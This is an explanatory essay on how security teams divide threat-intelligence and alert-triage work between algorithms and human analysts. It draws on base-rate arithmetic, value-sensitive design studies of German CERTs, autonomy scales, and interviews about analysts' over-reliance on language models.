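# Human-in-the-loop design for cyber threat intelligence: what to delegate to algorithms and how far analysts can supervise them

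## Threat intelligence work and the decisions in it

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers, their methods and the software weaknesses they exploit, collected and assessed so that an organisation can decide how to defend itself. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, uses "threat information" for anything that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker. It uses "threat intelligence" only for information that someone has combined, interpreted or enriched until it can support a decision. For example, an internet address that attackers use is threat information, and it becomes intelligence when someone adds that a ransomware group is using it this week against hospitals, through a flaw in a particular product.

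Analysts get their material from commercial vendors, open sources, peer teams and their own past incidents (Lendl, *The European Cyber Shield*, 2023). Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from public places such as social media, blogs and manufacturers' security advisories. The SANS Institute, a training organisation, surveyed 401 security professionals and found that most formal CTI teams have fewer than four full-time staff (*91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence*, 2026; CISOs are chief information security officers). In the same survey, 45% of organisations already used AI for CTI, mostly to summarise data and write reports.

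Algorithms can collect, sort, score and summarise reports, and some can block an attacker's traffic. In human-in-the-loop design, the designer decides which judgements to leave to the algorithm and how much of its work an analyst can see, check and change. The hard case is when an analyst is formally in charge of a decision but has no practical way to decide differently.

### CERTs and SOCs

A computer emergency response team (CERT) watches for threats, warns the organisations it serves and helps them during incidents. European law calls such a team a "computer security incident response team" (CSIRT), and Lendl, who works at the Austrian team CERT.at, treats the two names as interchangeable. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires these teams to monitor threats and vulnerabilities at national level, issue early warnings "if possible in near real-time", and respond to incidents.

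A security operations centre (SOC) monitors the systems of one organisation, or of several paying clients, and investigates and responds to what it finds. It works from logs of events such as people logging in, mail arriving and programs starting. Lendl notes that even a small organisation can produce millions of these events a day, nearly all of them harmless. A central system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), collects the events and uses detection rules to raise alerts about suspicious ones. Junior analysts first triage the alerts, deciding which to investigate and which to close, and pass the difficult ones to more senior colleagues.

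Lendl describes SOC work as mainly detection and CERT work as mainly response, but warns against treating them as separate. A SOC analyst who checks an alert is already doing incident response, and a response team that arrives at a live incident starts by setting up monitoring. What to delegate depends more on the material analysts handle than on which team they belong to. CERT analysts spend much of their day reading text by people they don't know, and have to judge whether it is true and who needs to know. SOC analysts mostly read machine records and judge whether an event was an attack. A CERT's mistake can reach many organisations as a bad warning, while a SOC's mistake usually affects one network, quickly.

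### From a post to a blocked address

Suppose a security researcher writes on a social network that a well-known manufacturer's remote-access gateway has a flaw that lets anyone in without a password if they send it a malformed request. She names the affected version, links to code that demonstrates the attack, and gives an internet address from which she has seen someone trying it. The manufacturer has said nothing yet. The post is invented, but the decisions it prompts are based largely on what practitioners said in interviews for *‘We Do Not Have the Capacity to Monitor All Media’* (Kaufhold, Riebe and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports interviews with 25 people at nine German CERTs and three other organisations, and presents a monitoring dashboard built for such teams.

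**Choosing sources.** Some of the CERTs followed selected experts on Twitter, mostly by hand; two did not monitor social media and relied on other agencies to pass on information. Where privacy law allows, software can monitor thousands of accounts around the clock and suggest new ones. One team leader said they evaluate information "by allowing or disallowing the sources", so choosing sources already meant judging their credibility. Posts from a researcher who is not on the list never reach the team, and no later step can correct the omission.

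**Extracting facts.** The next step is to extract the product, version, attacker's address and, if one has been assigned, the CVE number that identifies a known vulnerability in public databases. Pattern matching finds addresses and CVE numbers easily, and a language model can pull a version number out of a loosely worded sentence. Even small errors at this stage can affect later steps. If the tool reads version 9.1 as 9.7, a later filter will compare the wrong number with the customers' equipment and drop the post, even though the filter is working as designed.

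**Merging duplicates.** By the afternoon, forty people have repeated the news. One interviewee called redundant information "an unsolved problem in the CERT community". The dashboard removed reposts and entries with the same database identifier, but its users also wanted it to group all reports about one vulnerability and show a count. Merging too little leaves the analyst reading the same thing forty times, while merging too much can hide the one reply that matters, such as a warning that the manufacturer's patch does not work, among reports that everyone regards as old news.

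**Judging relevance.** Analysts need to know whether anybody the team serves runs this gateway. Participants wanted the dashboard to filter against a list of products in use, or to read that list from an organisation's equipment inventory. This comparison is easy to delegate if the list is correct, but a ministry that bought the gateway without telling its IT department will not be on the list and will get no warning. Alevizos and Dekker (2024), in *Towards an AI-Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence Processing Pipeline*, an opinion paper that proposes a use for AI at every stage of the work, concede that AI's effectiveness depends on the quality of such records.

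**Judging credibility** is harder. The CERT staff looked for links to websites they trusted and confirmation by known experts, and considered the author's earlier posts and the post's grammar. Alevizos and Dekker suggest automatic cross-checking, in which a report's credibility score rises when two independent sources carry it. Independence can be hard to establish, because forty posts that go back to one researcher are still one source. Johnson and colleagues point out that an organisation that cannot identify the original sources may be unable to confirm that it has heard from more than one. Kaufhold and colleagues discussed a credibility algorithm for their dashboard but did not finish it. Their participants thought such algorithms might be a useful addition but could not replace manual assessment, though this was an opinion and not a test of the algorithms. A team that believes a hoax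 could have administrators shut down a working gateway, while a team that dismisses a true post loses the early warning it monitors social media to get.

**Judging criticality** means deciding how bad a flaw is and how soon anyone must act. Vulnerability databases publish a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The first score usually describes the flaw in general. Further metrics adjust it for the availability of attack code and the importance of the product to a particular organisation, and the dashboard's algorithm used these metrics to compute a priority. Repeated reports prove little about credibility, but they are of some use here. One participant had written a program to follow security news sites, reasoning that a flaw everybody reports needs urgent attention. A score that is too low leaves the gateway open while the team deals with routine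 patches, whereas one that is too high takes up staff time and makes the next high score easier to ignore. The same participant described being bound by the published number even when it seemed wrong: "I could never argue in front of a secretary of state" that a high score was not that severe. Being able to edit the score would not have helped, because a personal judgement is harder to defend to a superior than a published score.

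Ministries, companies and citizens need different versions of a warning, and a template or a language model can draft all of them. If a draft names the wrong countermeasure, readers may remain exposed while believing they are protected. Several people then have to approve the warning, which one interviewee found very time-consuming because the approvers have other work. Each extra approval is another chance to catch a mistake, but it also delays the warning by some hours while the vulnerability stays open.

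A SOC that receives an attacker's address can load it into devices that block it, or write a detection rule that raises an alert on any contact with it. Software can do either without waiting for a person. Blocking an address that belongs to a shared hosting service also cuts off legitimate traffic, but if nobody acts, the attacker keeps trying. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to confirm first that the information is correct, that the threat is relevant to them, and that they understand the risks of both using the information and leaving it unused. If the attacker is already inside the network, the SOC moves to containment, which means limiting the attack, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account.

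### Counting mistakes

Any of these filters can err in two directions. A false positive is a harmless event that the filter treats as a threat, and a false negative is a real threat that it treats as harmless. Two ratios describe how a filter performs:

- Precision = real threats flagged ÷ everything flagged
- Recall = real threats flagged ÷ all real threats

Loosening a filter usually raises recall and lowers precision. Recall also falls with each filter in a chain. If five filters each keep 95% of the real threats they receive, and their errors are unrelated, only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the real threats pass through all five.

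Precision suffers most from the rarity of real attacks. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Count the records in groups of ten and there are 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Now give the site a detector that catches 99% of intrusions and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events:

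- True alarms: 2 × 0.99 ≈ 2
- False alarms: 99,998 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 2 ÷ 1,002 ≈ 0.2%

About one alarm in five hundred is real. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the events correctly, so overall accuracy is a nearly worthless measure here.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write *p* for the share of events that are intrusions (the base rate), *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that the detector flags. Then

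precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 0.00002, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is also tiny. Axelsson calculated that even a detector with perfect recall can flag at most one harmless event in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. Recall affects precision much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at the stricter false-alarm rate reduces precision from 66% to 58%.

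Axelsson had to assume his numbers, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from 115 million network alerts over four years at the SOC of a US supercomputing centre. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. Even at 24,000 alerts a day, its nine members would have had about eleven seconds per alert if they had all done nothing but triage for eight hours.

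Most of the other alerts were not strictly mistakes. At least 27% recorded real attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report in *99% False Positives* that SOC practitioners also attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers. Telling a benign trigger from an attack takes knowledge of the organisation, which the alert may not contain. Yang and colleagues also found that network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period, so even perfect triage of those alerts would have missed them. They studied one unusually open research network and had no access to alerts from other sensors, but the imbalance in their alerts is of the kind Axelsson predicted.

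SOCs respond by reducing the number of alerts analysts see. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe a class of algorithms that suppress probable false positives before they reach the analyst's queue. Staff can also narrow the detection rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) separates this from triage because closing an alert affects one event, whereas narrowing a rule is permanent and also suppresses future alerts.

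### The loop, and two kinds of autonomy

A person is *in the loop* if the system waits for them to approve each action, *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene, and *out of the loop* if they take no part. These labels fit single decisions better than whole products. The analyst who signs every warning about the gateway is in the loop for warnings, but out of the loop for posts that the source list or the product filter has already dropped. Since 2020, a router at the supercomputing centre has handled some alerts without human involvement, for example by blocking the addresses concerned. The staff are on the loop for those blocks if somebody reviews them and can lift one in time, and out of the loop otherwise.

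Surveys rarely go into such detail. The SANS Institute announcement describes the "human-in-the-loop model" as holding firm in CTI but does not define the term, which could cover both approving a summary and approving a block, two different jobs. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Without a defined workflow, it is hard to know at which step a person checks the output.

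Researchers use "autonomy" in two senses. System autonomy is how far a tool acts without human approval, and human-factors researchers grade it in levels. Operator autonomy is the analyst's ability to control the tool and make the decisions the task needs. Both are low when a tool asks permission for every block but shows the analyst only a score and two buttons. Both can be high when a tool blocks addresses by itself under rules the analyst wrote, keeps a readable log and lets the analyst lift any block. In practice, the wish to save time often conflicts with operator autonomy. *Values and Value Conflicts in the Context of OSINT Technologies* (Riebe, Bäumler and colleagues, 2023) examines this conflict among the makers and users of such tools.

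A designer therefore has to consider whether to delegate each decision to an algorithm. The answer depends on how often the algorithm errs at the base rate it will meet in practice, how much harm each kind of error does, and whether anyone would notice in time to undo it. A wrongly merged repost does little harm and is easy to separate again. A missing source can go unnoticed for years. People notice when a hospital's server goes offline, but by then the harm may be done.

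Analysts supervising the tasks delegated to algorithms need to see the original post behind each summary and the reasons behind each score, and to be able to change the source list, the product list and the score itself. They also need time to do this and the backing of their superiors when their answer differs from the algorithm's. The screen should also show a sample of what the filters discarded. Without it, analysts can still correct false positives, which appear in the queue, but have almost no way of finding a false negative before an attacker exploits the missed threat.

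## A design study with German emergency response teams

Every control an analyst might want takes time, including checking a sample of discarded posts. Riebe and three colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt studied the trade-off between control and time while their group was building an OSINT tool for German CERTs in CYWARN, a government-funded project. They published the results in *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*, online in 2023 and in an issue in 2024. They asked which values matter to the people concerned when developers build such tools with machine learning, and where those values conflict. One conflict they found was over which decisions designers should hand to algorithms and how far users should be able to supervise them.

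Riebe and colleagues used value sensitive design. Designers who use this method identify the values of the people a technology will affect, meaning anything those people or groups consider important in life, and look for conflicts between them while they can still change the technology. Two values conflict when they require incompatible designs and neither clearly outweighs the other. The method has a conceptual part (working out whom the technology affects), an empirical part (asking them) and a technical part (turning the answers into features). Riebe and colleagues carried out the first two, so their proposals were reasoned but not yet built or tried.

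The study began with a review of the technical literature. A search of four databases up to May 2021 produced 945 journal and conference papers, of which 73 described the development of an OSINT tool for cybersecurity. About three-quarters of these tools were meant mainly for gathering CTI. Forty-five used classification, in which an algorithm sorts items into categories such as relevant and irrelevant, but only five papers offered a way to assess the quality or credibility of a report. Just 11 of the 73 discussed ethical, legal or social issues. The review covers what academic developers chose to write about and leaves out the commercial products that many security teams use.

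The researchers then interviewed nine people for an average of 74 minutes each. Five worked in CERTs, four of them for German states and one for a university. Three came from other organisations that might use such a tool, and one regularly posted the kind of security news it would collect. The researchers also held a focus group with seven members of the CYWARN project, one of whom worked for a state CERT. The "developers" in this study were therefore mostly discussing a hypothetical use of their own product. Interviews with five CERT employees can reveal problems but not how common they are, even among German public-sector teams.

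### Ten values and eight conflicts

The researchers marked every passage in the ten transcripts that presented a value as important. One passage could count towards several values.

| Value | What it meant for the tool | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct data and correct algorithmic decisions | 69 |
| Security | Protecting clients' systems, and the tool itself | 68 |
| Efficiency | Doing the work with less time and staff | 67 |
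| Accountability and responsibility | Somebody answers for warnings and mistakes | 27 |
| Autonomy | Analysts control the tool and make the decisions their task needs | 27 |
| Transparency | Users and outsiders can find out how the tool works | 27 |
| Privacy | People decide what others learn about them | 25 |
| Ownership and property | Rights to hold data and to profit from software | 22 |
| Freedom from bias | No group is systematically worse off | 21 |
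| Trust | Confidence in sources, and in whoever runs the tool | 19 |

The table has two and a half times as many passages about efficiency as about autonomy, but these counts don't measure how much each value matters. CERTs want these tools to save time, so participants naturally talked about that. Efficiency came up in all ten conversations and autonomy in six. In the conversations where each came up, efficiency averaged 6.7 passages and autonomy 4.5, which is a much smaller gap. Riebe and colleagues also report no exercise in which participants ranked the values or traded one off against another. If an analyst mentions once that she will never sign a warning she can't check, that adds only one passage to the count, even though she couldn't use a tool designed without regard for it.

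The same transcripts yielded eight conflicts:

- **Privacy and ownership:** CERTs may want to use personal data that its subjects would rather keep out of their hands.
- **Privacy and efficiency:** automated collection saves time, but the law forbids it to some CERTs.
- **Transparency and security:** an attacker who knows which sources an algorithm learns from can feed it false data.
- **Transparency and ownership:** developers who disclose their training data and algorithms may find it harder to sell the product.
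- **Efficiency and accountability:** manual checks make it clear who decided, and use up staff time.
- **Efficiency and freedom from bias:** a machine-written warning is quick, but may not suit readers with less technical knowledge.
- **Efficiency and autonomy:** control by analysts slows the work down.
- **Accuracy and trust:** a trusted source can still be wrong.

Some of these trade-offs may be milder than they look. In her dissertation, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs*, Riebe (2023) reports that collecting less data, by relying on networks of experts, improved a system's performance and was also preferable on legal and social grounds. A designer who does this gives up little efficiency for privacy.

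### Speed against control

The conflict between efficiency and autonomy is harder to avoid. Response teams are under real pressure to work efficiently. *The Impact of Organizational Structure and Technology Use on Collaborative Practices* (Riebe, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) reports that CERT staff spent up to two hours a day checking manufacturers' websites and security advisories by hand, and then had to remove duplicates manually. State teams also struggled to recruit because private employers pay more.

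To preserve their autonomy, participants wanted to adapt the selection of sources, have experienced analysts judge relevance, and set priorities that fit their own infrastructure. The most emphatic was an employee of the university CERT, who said that technology "should be a tool for people" and feared that AI would lead analysts into "blinkered thinking and an increasingly narrow focus". Much of the study's case for autonomy comes from this one interview.

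At each of these controls, the work waits for a person. One focus group participant warned that extra manual checks would make decisions much slower. A designer trying to save time will replace original posts with summaries, drop confirmation steps and raise the score a report needs before anyone sees it, but each of these changes removes a chance for the analyst to step in.

Suppose a team receives 200 reports a day and needs three minutes to read each one, which comes to ten hours of work. A tool that ranks the reports lets an analyst read only the top 40, in two hours. The team has saved eight hours and given up any say over the other 160 reports. (These numbers are invented. Riebe and colleagues timed nothing, so their study can't tell a designer how many minutes a particular control costs.)

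Saving time on one task can also give analysts more control over another. The security officer of a state-owned company told the researchers that if a tool collected reports for him, he would probably evaluate them more intensively, and might look much harder at those he had previously just passed on to everyone. This seems to me a plausible hope for such tools in general, but it depends on his managers letting him use the saved time this way.

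### Who does which task

Riebe and colleagues recommend leaving fact extraction and the merging of duplicates to algorithms. The work is repetitive, there is a lot of it, and the interviewees themselves suggested automating it. Named-entity recognition picks out product names and version numbers from reports in different formats, and clustering groups reports about the same flaw. The researchers list as an observation that machine learning outperforms analysts at extracting information from long texts, but they never compared a model with an analyst, so this was an expectation.

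In the two-step procedure for relevance and credibility, the algorithm makes a first assessment and the analyst, who can see the reasons for it, makes the final decision. An algorithm can check thousands of posts against fixed relevance criteria in seconds, but analysts know things about their clients' systems that the criteria leave out. Analysts' knowledge also has gaps. One state CERT employee claimed "a pretty good overview" of the software used in the state, but not detailed knowledge.

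To rate credibility, the algorithm compares a post's features with those of earlier reports that people judged credible or not. The analyst uses this rating, does some further research and may ask an outside expert. One interviewee said that trusted sources sometimes publish nonsense, so the researchers advise developers to rate a report's content as well as its source, and to show users the criteria.

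They chose two steps here because people and algorithms can both do part of the job. They cite earlier research on human-AI teams that found people trust an AI least when its expertise completely overlaps with their own. A clear boundary between the machine's assessment and the analyst's decision is meant to show the strengths and weaknesses of both.

The paper recommends that people assess criticality. Outside experts who know the affected product and the attack code judge how severe a flaw is in general, often as a CVSS score, and analysts then decide whether it is urgent for the organisations they serve. This recommendation is based on three interviewees, two from state CERTs and one from the state-owned company. The paper doesn't fully explain why a machine may make a first assessment of relevance but not of criticality, when both depend on knowing the clients' systems. One likely reason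 is that people have to act at once when a flaw is rated "critical", and somebody has to defend that rating to a minister. Another is that outside experts already supply the general score, so automating it would save a CERT little work.

Other work from the same group puts this boundary in doubt. Kuehn, Relke and Reuter (2022), in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Prediction based on Open Source Intelligence Information Sources*, worked on predicting the severity scores by machine. If outside experts start to rely on such predictions, a CERT whose analysts judge criticality themselves will still start from a machine-predicted score.

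For warnings, the design has a language model draft passages from a few settings, such as the type of threat and the intended readers, and an analyst adapt them. Two state CERT employees doubted that the technology of the time could write for a particular audience unaided. This part of the study has aged most, because the journal accepted the paper in November 2022, before the spread of today's language models. A second objection applies however well the model writes. Superiors have to approve warnings because they are politically accountable for them, and one interviewee saw "too many sensitivities or responsibilities involved to automate something like this".

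### What the group built

Kaufhold and colleagues developed their dashboard in three rounds between 2021 and 2023. The team included three of the four people who wrote the values study. The dashboard shows security advisories, known vulnerabilities, technical traces of attacks and social media posts in four columns. Users can search across all four, filter each one, pin important entries and follow a link to the original source.

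Twenty-five people, 22 who worked in incident response and three researchers, tried it while thinking aloud in video sessions of about an hour. The team had prepared set tasks, such as assessing the critical flaws in a particular browser version, but the first participants preferred to explore on their own. Only three people did the set tasks, which made it hard to compare participants' performance. *Cyber Threat Observatory* (Kaufhold, Basyurt and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the first 12 sessions, so the two papers are not separate evaluations.

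All participants welcomed having their main sources in one place, but some worried that the tool would add to the overload it was meant to relieve. One team leader, who said half a staff position covered this work around the clock, spoke of "simply far too much information". Five participants wanted the columns linked, so that a post by a known researcher, a high severity score and a matching advisory would together raise an alarm.

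Of the tasks set out in the values study, the dashboard best supports those at the start and end of the process. It collects information automatically, and it drafts warnings from templates with drop-down menus and placeholders, which one participant thought "would save a lot of work". Users still set filters for relevance by hand. The approval system was not mature enough to test, so it is unknown whether the tool would shorten the wait for signatures.

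The credibility algorithm was not finished, so the two-step procedure lacked its first step. The dashboard did compute a priority for each vulnerability, although the earlier interviewees had wanted people to judge criticality. Four participants found it useful to adjust the published score for local conditions. Kaufhold and colleagues did not rigorously evaluate the priority algorithm, and they describe the dashboard as validated only in the laboratory. They did not measure time saved or threats missed.

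They also propose letting analysts do more than overrule individual classifications. Analysts would see the classifier's explanations and probabilities, and retrain it with a few examples of their own when its results were poor. An analyst who noticed that the classifier kept dropping posts about remote-access gateways could then correct the classifier itself.

The 2024 paper repeats quotations that Riebe and colleagues published in 2021, so it is a less independent check on the group's earlier work than one would expect from its 25 preliminary interviews. The group's papers draw on a small circle of German teams, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate researchers had interviewed separate teams.

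### What a second judgement adds

The two-step procedure is supposed to combine the algorithm's speed with the analyst's judgement. Whether it does depends on what analysts do when the algorithm is wrong. Let *a* be the share of real threats that the algorithm rates as harmless. Let *m* be the share that the analyst misses when the algorithm is right, and *w* the share the analyst misses when it is wrong. Then

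threats missed overall = (1 − *a*)*m* + *aw*.

Take an algorithm that misses 10% of real threats and an analyst who, working alone, misses 20%. The figures are again invented:

| What the analyst does with the rating | Missed when the algorithm is right | Missed when it is wrong | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uses it, but still checks | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Nearly always accepts it | 2% | 90% | 10.8% |

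In all three rows, a person formally makes every final decision, but the results differ. An analyst who ignores the rating gains nothing from the algorithm. One who nearly always accepts it does slightly worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the team has also paid for the analyst's time. The analyst and algorithm together do better than either alone only in the middle row, where the analyst takes the algorithm's help when it is right and judges independently when it is wrong, without knowing in advance which cases are which.

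Riebe and colleagues assume something like the middle row but did not test it, and only controlled experiments can show how often analysts achieve it. One reason for doubt is that the credibility algorithm, as they describe it, learns from reports that people have already judged, so it can pick up the analysts' blind spots. If a team has always believed a well-known researcher, both the algorithm and the analyst will tend to believe her when she is wrong. Showing the analyst the algorithm's criteria won't help much if the analyst shares them.

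A team could ask analysts to record their own view of a report before they see the algorithm's rating. This would keep the rating from influencing their judgement, though the analysts and the algorithm could still miss the same things. It would also use up much of the time the algorithm was meant to save, so the team could do it for only a small share of reports, which would still show how often the two disagree.

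The table also assumes that the analyst looks at every report. In the example of 200 reports a day, nobody reads the bottom 160, so the analyst misses every real threat among them. Reading ten of the 160 at random takes half an hour. If one of the 160 is a real threat, the chance of finding it that day is 10 in 160, or about 6%. Over several months, these daily samples give the team a fair idea of how often its filter misses real threats, but they will rarely catch a particular one.

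The focus group raised this problem as a legal question, asking whether a CERT is liable for failing to act on a vulnerability that is public on social media if the relevance algorithm marks it as irrelevant. Riebe and colleagues leave the question unresolved, and the answer will depend partly on a team's statutory duties. The two-step procedure does not settle it, because the analyst formally makes the final decision but cannot assess a post that the tool has hidden. Responsibility might lie with whoever set the threshold, with the developer, or with the manager who decided that two hours of reading a day were enough.

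The researchers recommend a committee of stakeholders to review the algorithms, clearer guidelines for public bodies, and tools that document operators' decisions without slowing them down too much. If the tool missed a threat because it dropped the relevant posts, the log would be empty, since operators would never have seen them. The tool would also have to record the posts it dropped, each post's score, and who had set the threshold at the time.

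## Interviews and surveys of security staff

Riebe and colleagues based their division of tasks on a few interviews, mostly with people in German response teams. In two larger interview studies, security staff in other kinds of organisation said which decisions they would hand to a machine, and on what conditions. Participants in the first study were mainly senior managers, who decide which tools to buy and how staff may use them. The second also included analysts and engineers.

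### How managers decide what to delegate

For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts between November 2023 and January 2024. Nearly all worked for organisations in Switzerland, and 25 were managers, most of them chief information security officers (CISOs). Each expert described their tasks. The interviewer explained a five-level scale of system autonomy and asked which level would suit each task. The experts rarely used AI for this work yet, so their answers were mostly predictions about what they would accept.

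| Level | What the tool does | When experts would accept it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers options, and a person chooses | The task needs creativity, personal responsibility or knowledge of the organisation | Risk assessment, writing policies |
| 2 | Proposes an action and waits for approval | There is time to wait, and a mistake could have wide effects | Patching, isolating infected computers |
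| 3 | Acts unless a person vetoes it | The effects are wide and hard to reverse | Managing storage |
| 4 | Acts, then informs a person | Time is short and the action is reversible | Configuring firewalls, analysing logs |
| 5 | Acts without informing anyone | The task is routine and can do little harm | Managing user privileges, detecting malware |

A person is in the loop at levels 1 and 2, on the loop at level 3 and out of the loop at level 5. Level 4 counts as on the loop only if somebody reads the notice in time to undo the action. The experts had trouble understanding level 3 or matching tasks to it. This matters because a veto is the obvious compromise when approval is too slow and full automation is too risky.

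Some of the placements are questionable. Roch and colleagues put continuous security monitoring at level 5 but elsewhere put network traffic monitoring at level 4. Malware detection is also an odd example of a task that can do little harm, since a missed infection can be disastrous. The experts may have been thinking more about the harm a tool can do when it acts than the harm that results when it misses something.

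Roch and colleagues turned the experts' reasoning into a framework with two stages. The first concerns the task and the expert's trust in the tool. Tasks that involve a lot of data are better suited to a machine, and more autonomy makes sense for urgent ones. Trust depends on whether people can oversee the tool, on their past experience with AI, and on transparency about the reasons for a result and about how the developer built the model and handles data. In the second stage, the expert weighs the benefits of using a machine against the risks, considering how often it errs, how far the damage would spread, and whether anyone could reverse it.

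In the gateway example, blocking the attacker's address is urgent, easy for software and easy to reverse, so the framework suggests level 4. If the address belongs to a shared hosting service that customers rely on, blocking it could do much more damage, and level 2 looks better. The right level can therefore change from one address to the next, even though the software does the same thing.

Designers can't tell from the framework how much weight to give each factor. Isolating an infected computer is usually reversible, and one security architect said that ransomware sometimes breaks out less than an hour after the first infection. By that reasoning, isolation belongs at level 4, but the experts generally wanted to approve it first. The same architect said he had relatively little trust in systems that act autonomously.

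Many experts expected to build trust in an AI tool much as they would in a new employee, starting it on minor tasks, watching it closely and giving it more freedom if it did well. Seven of the 27 said they did not trust AI. Building trust this way can fail with a filter, because users mostly see the items it shows them. A filter that silently drops one real threat a month can look just as reliable as one that drops none, and its users will relax their checks at the same rate. Roch and colleagues argue that experts who instead insist on validating every action lose the speed they wanted from the tool.

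### What SOC staff would give a language model

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three red teamers, who attack their own side's defences to find weaknesses. All had used large language models. On an online whiteboard, each participant brainstormed uses for these models, rated their impact and feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow. The interviewer then asked them to argue against their own design.

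The researchers identified 15 uses in six groups. These were the main ones:

| Group | Uses | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing tools and detection rules | A quick start, but models mix up products and lack knowledge of the customer's systems |
| Detection | Finding anomalies in logs, spotting phishing | Low feasibility for anomalies, more promise for phishing |
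| Analysis | Triage, malware analysis, searching for attackers that no alert has revealed | Welcome as help, but most opposed automating triage |
| Response | Planning, containment, incident reports | Well suited to reports; disagreement over automatic containment |
| Communication | Summaries for executives and customers | Already works, with modest benefits |
| Knowledge | Summarising threat intelligence, explaining unfamiliar logs, training new staff | Very useful, and partly in use |

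Thurner and colleagues recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation. They counted a use as experience-based if at least one participant had tried it, so "in use" doesn't mean that the use is common.

Participants gave three main reasons for keeping models away from core decisions. They wanted detection to give the same answer every time, and one red teamer said, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." They also thought there were too many logs to feed to a model, and that models lacked local knowledge. One SOC manager's model kept flagging backups as data theft because both involve large encrypted transfers at night. Benign triggers like these already fill SOC queues.

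About half the participants blamed such errors on SOCs that fail to give models the right data. Thurner and colleagues caution that security experts may misjudge why a model fails. Views about the models' own limits also date quickly. Some participants called unscrambling disguised malware code an "unsolvable problem" for language models, but they were judging the models of that period. Missing data will remain a problem even with a better model, which will still flag the backups if it isn't given their schedule.

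Almost all participants found models helpful for summarising threat intelligence. One CISO said so much arrives each day that processing it all by hand is impossible. Participants tended to treat summarising as low-level work and doubted that model bias mattered for it. They underrated the task, because a summary, like a badly merged group of posts, can hide the one reply that matters.

Participants disagreed most openly about containment. One analyst thought automated action was too risky, while another thought delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a mistakenly locked account the next day. The CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Overall, only a minority of participants would trust a language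 model to make decisions on its own.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

A few years earlier, practitioners complained mostly about false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs for their 2022 paper. The "99%" in its title comes from one lead analyst, who was describing his own SOC and did not report a measurement. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. When asked whether the tools frequently missed attacks, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral, which makes sense because staff rarely see the attacks their tools miss.

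Eighteen of the 20 also thought it important to keep a human in the loop for detection and preliminary analysis. Alahmadi and colleagues open their paper with a case in which human oversight did not stop attackers from stealing data, the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target. Before the breach, a new tool detected the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, who took no action. Security staff had also turned off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically, which left the response to people. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm.

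Thurner and colleagues found that the main worry shifts towards missed attacks as staff delegate more to language models. One CISO said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The researchers asked participants to rate five risks: hallucination (a model making things up), bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Participants rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview, above hallucination. They feared it mainly because an analyst who trusts a wrong "harmless" verdict lets a real attack through.

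They mostly blamed human factors. Junior analysts may not know enough to challenge the model, and tired or hurried analysts take its answer as a shortcut. A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation. People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. Over time, analysts' checking skills fade and their trust in the model grows. A SOC manager said staff get used to a model that works well, until "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier".

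This tool has moved from level 2 to something like level 4 on Roch and colleagues' scale, although nobody decided that it should. An analyst still presses the approval button, so an auditor would see a human in the loop. This is probably the clearest account in either study of how someone can lose control of a decision while formally remaining in charge of it.

The rating for "over-reliance" still reflects what people fear. The interviewers supplied the term and defined it as a danger to human oversight, which may have raised the rating. But participants had voiced other concerns before they saw the list, and a few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output.

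Most participants wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This helps only if people do check, and it makes their queue longer. Participants named time pressure and fatigue as causes of over-reliance, so a longer queue could increase over-reliance. Many also wanted the model to show its reasoning and sources, but one engineer warned that a model can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. Some thought only experts could reliably spot such errors, which is a problem if the tools are meant mainly to help junior staff.

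### Why they would adopt the tools anyway

Earlier studies of AI in SOCs reported low adoption because staff doubted its reliability. Many of Thurner and colleagues' participants had similar doubts about language models but were very willing to adopt them. They said competitors were investing heavily, and one engineer at a company that runs SOCs for clients said there was "no turning back now". The CISOs argued that there were too many alerts to handle without automation.

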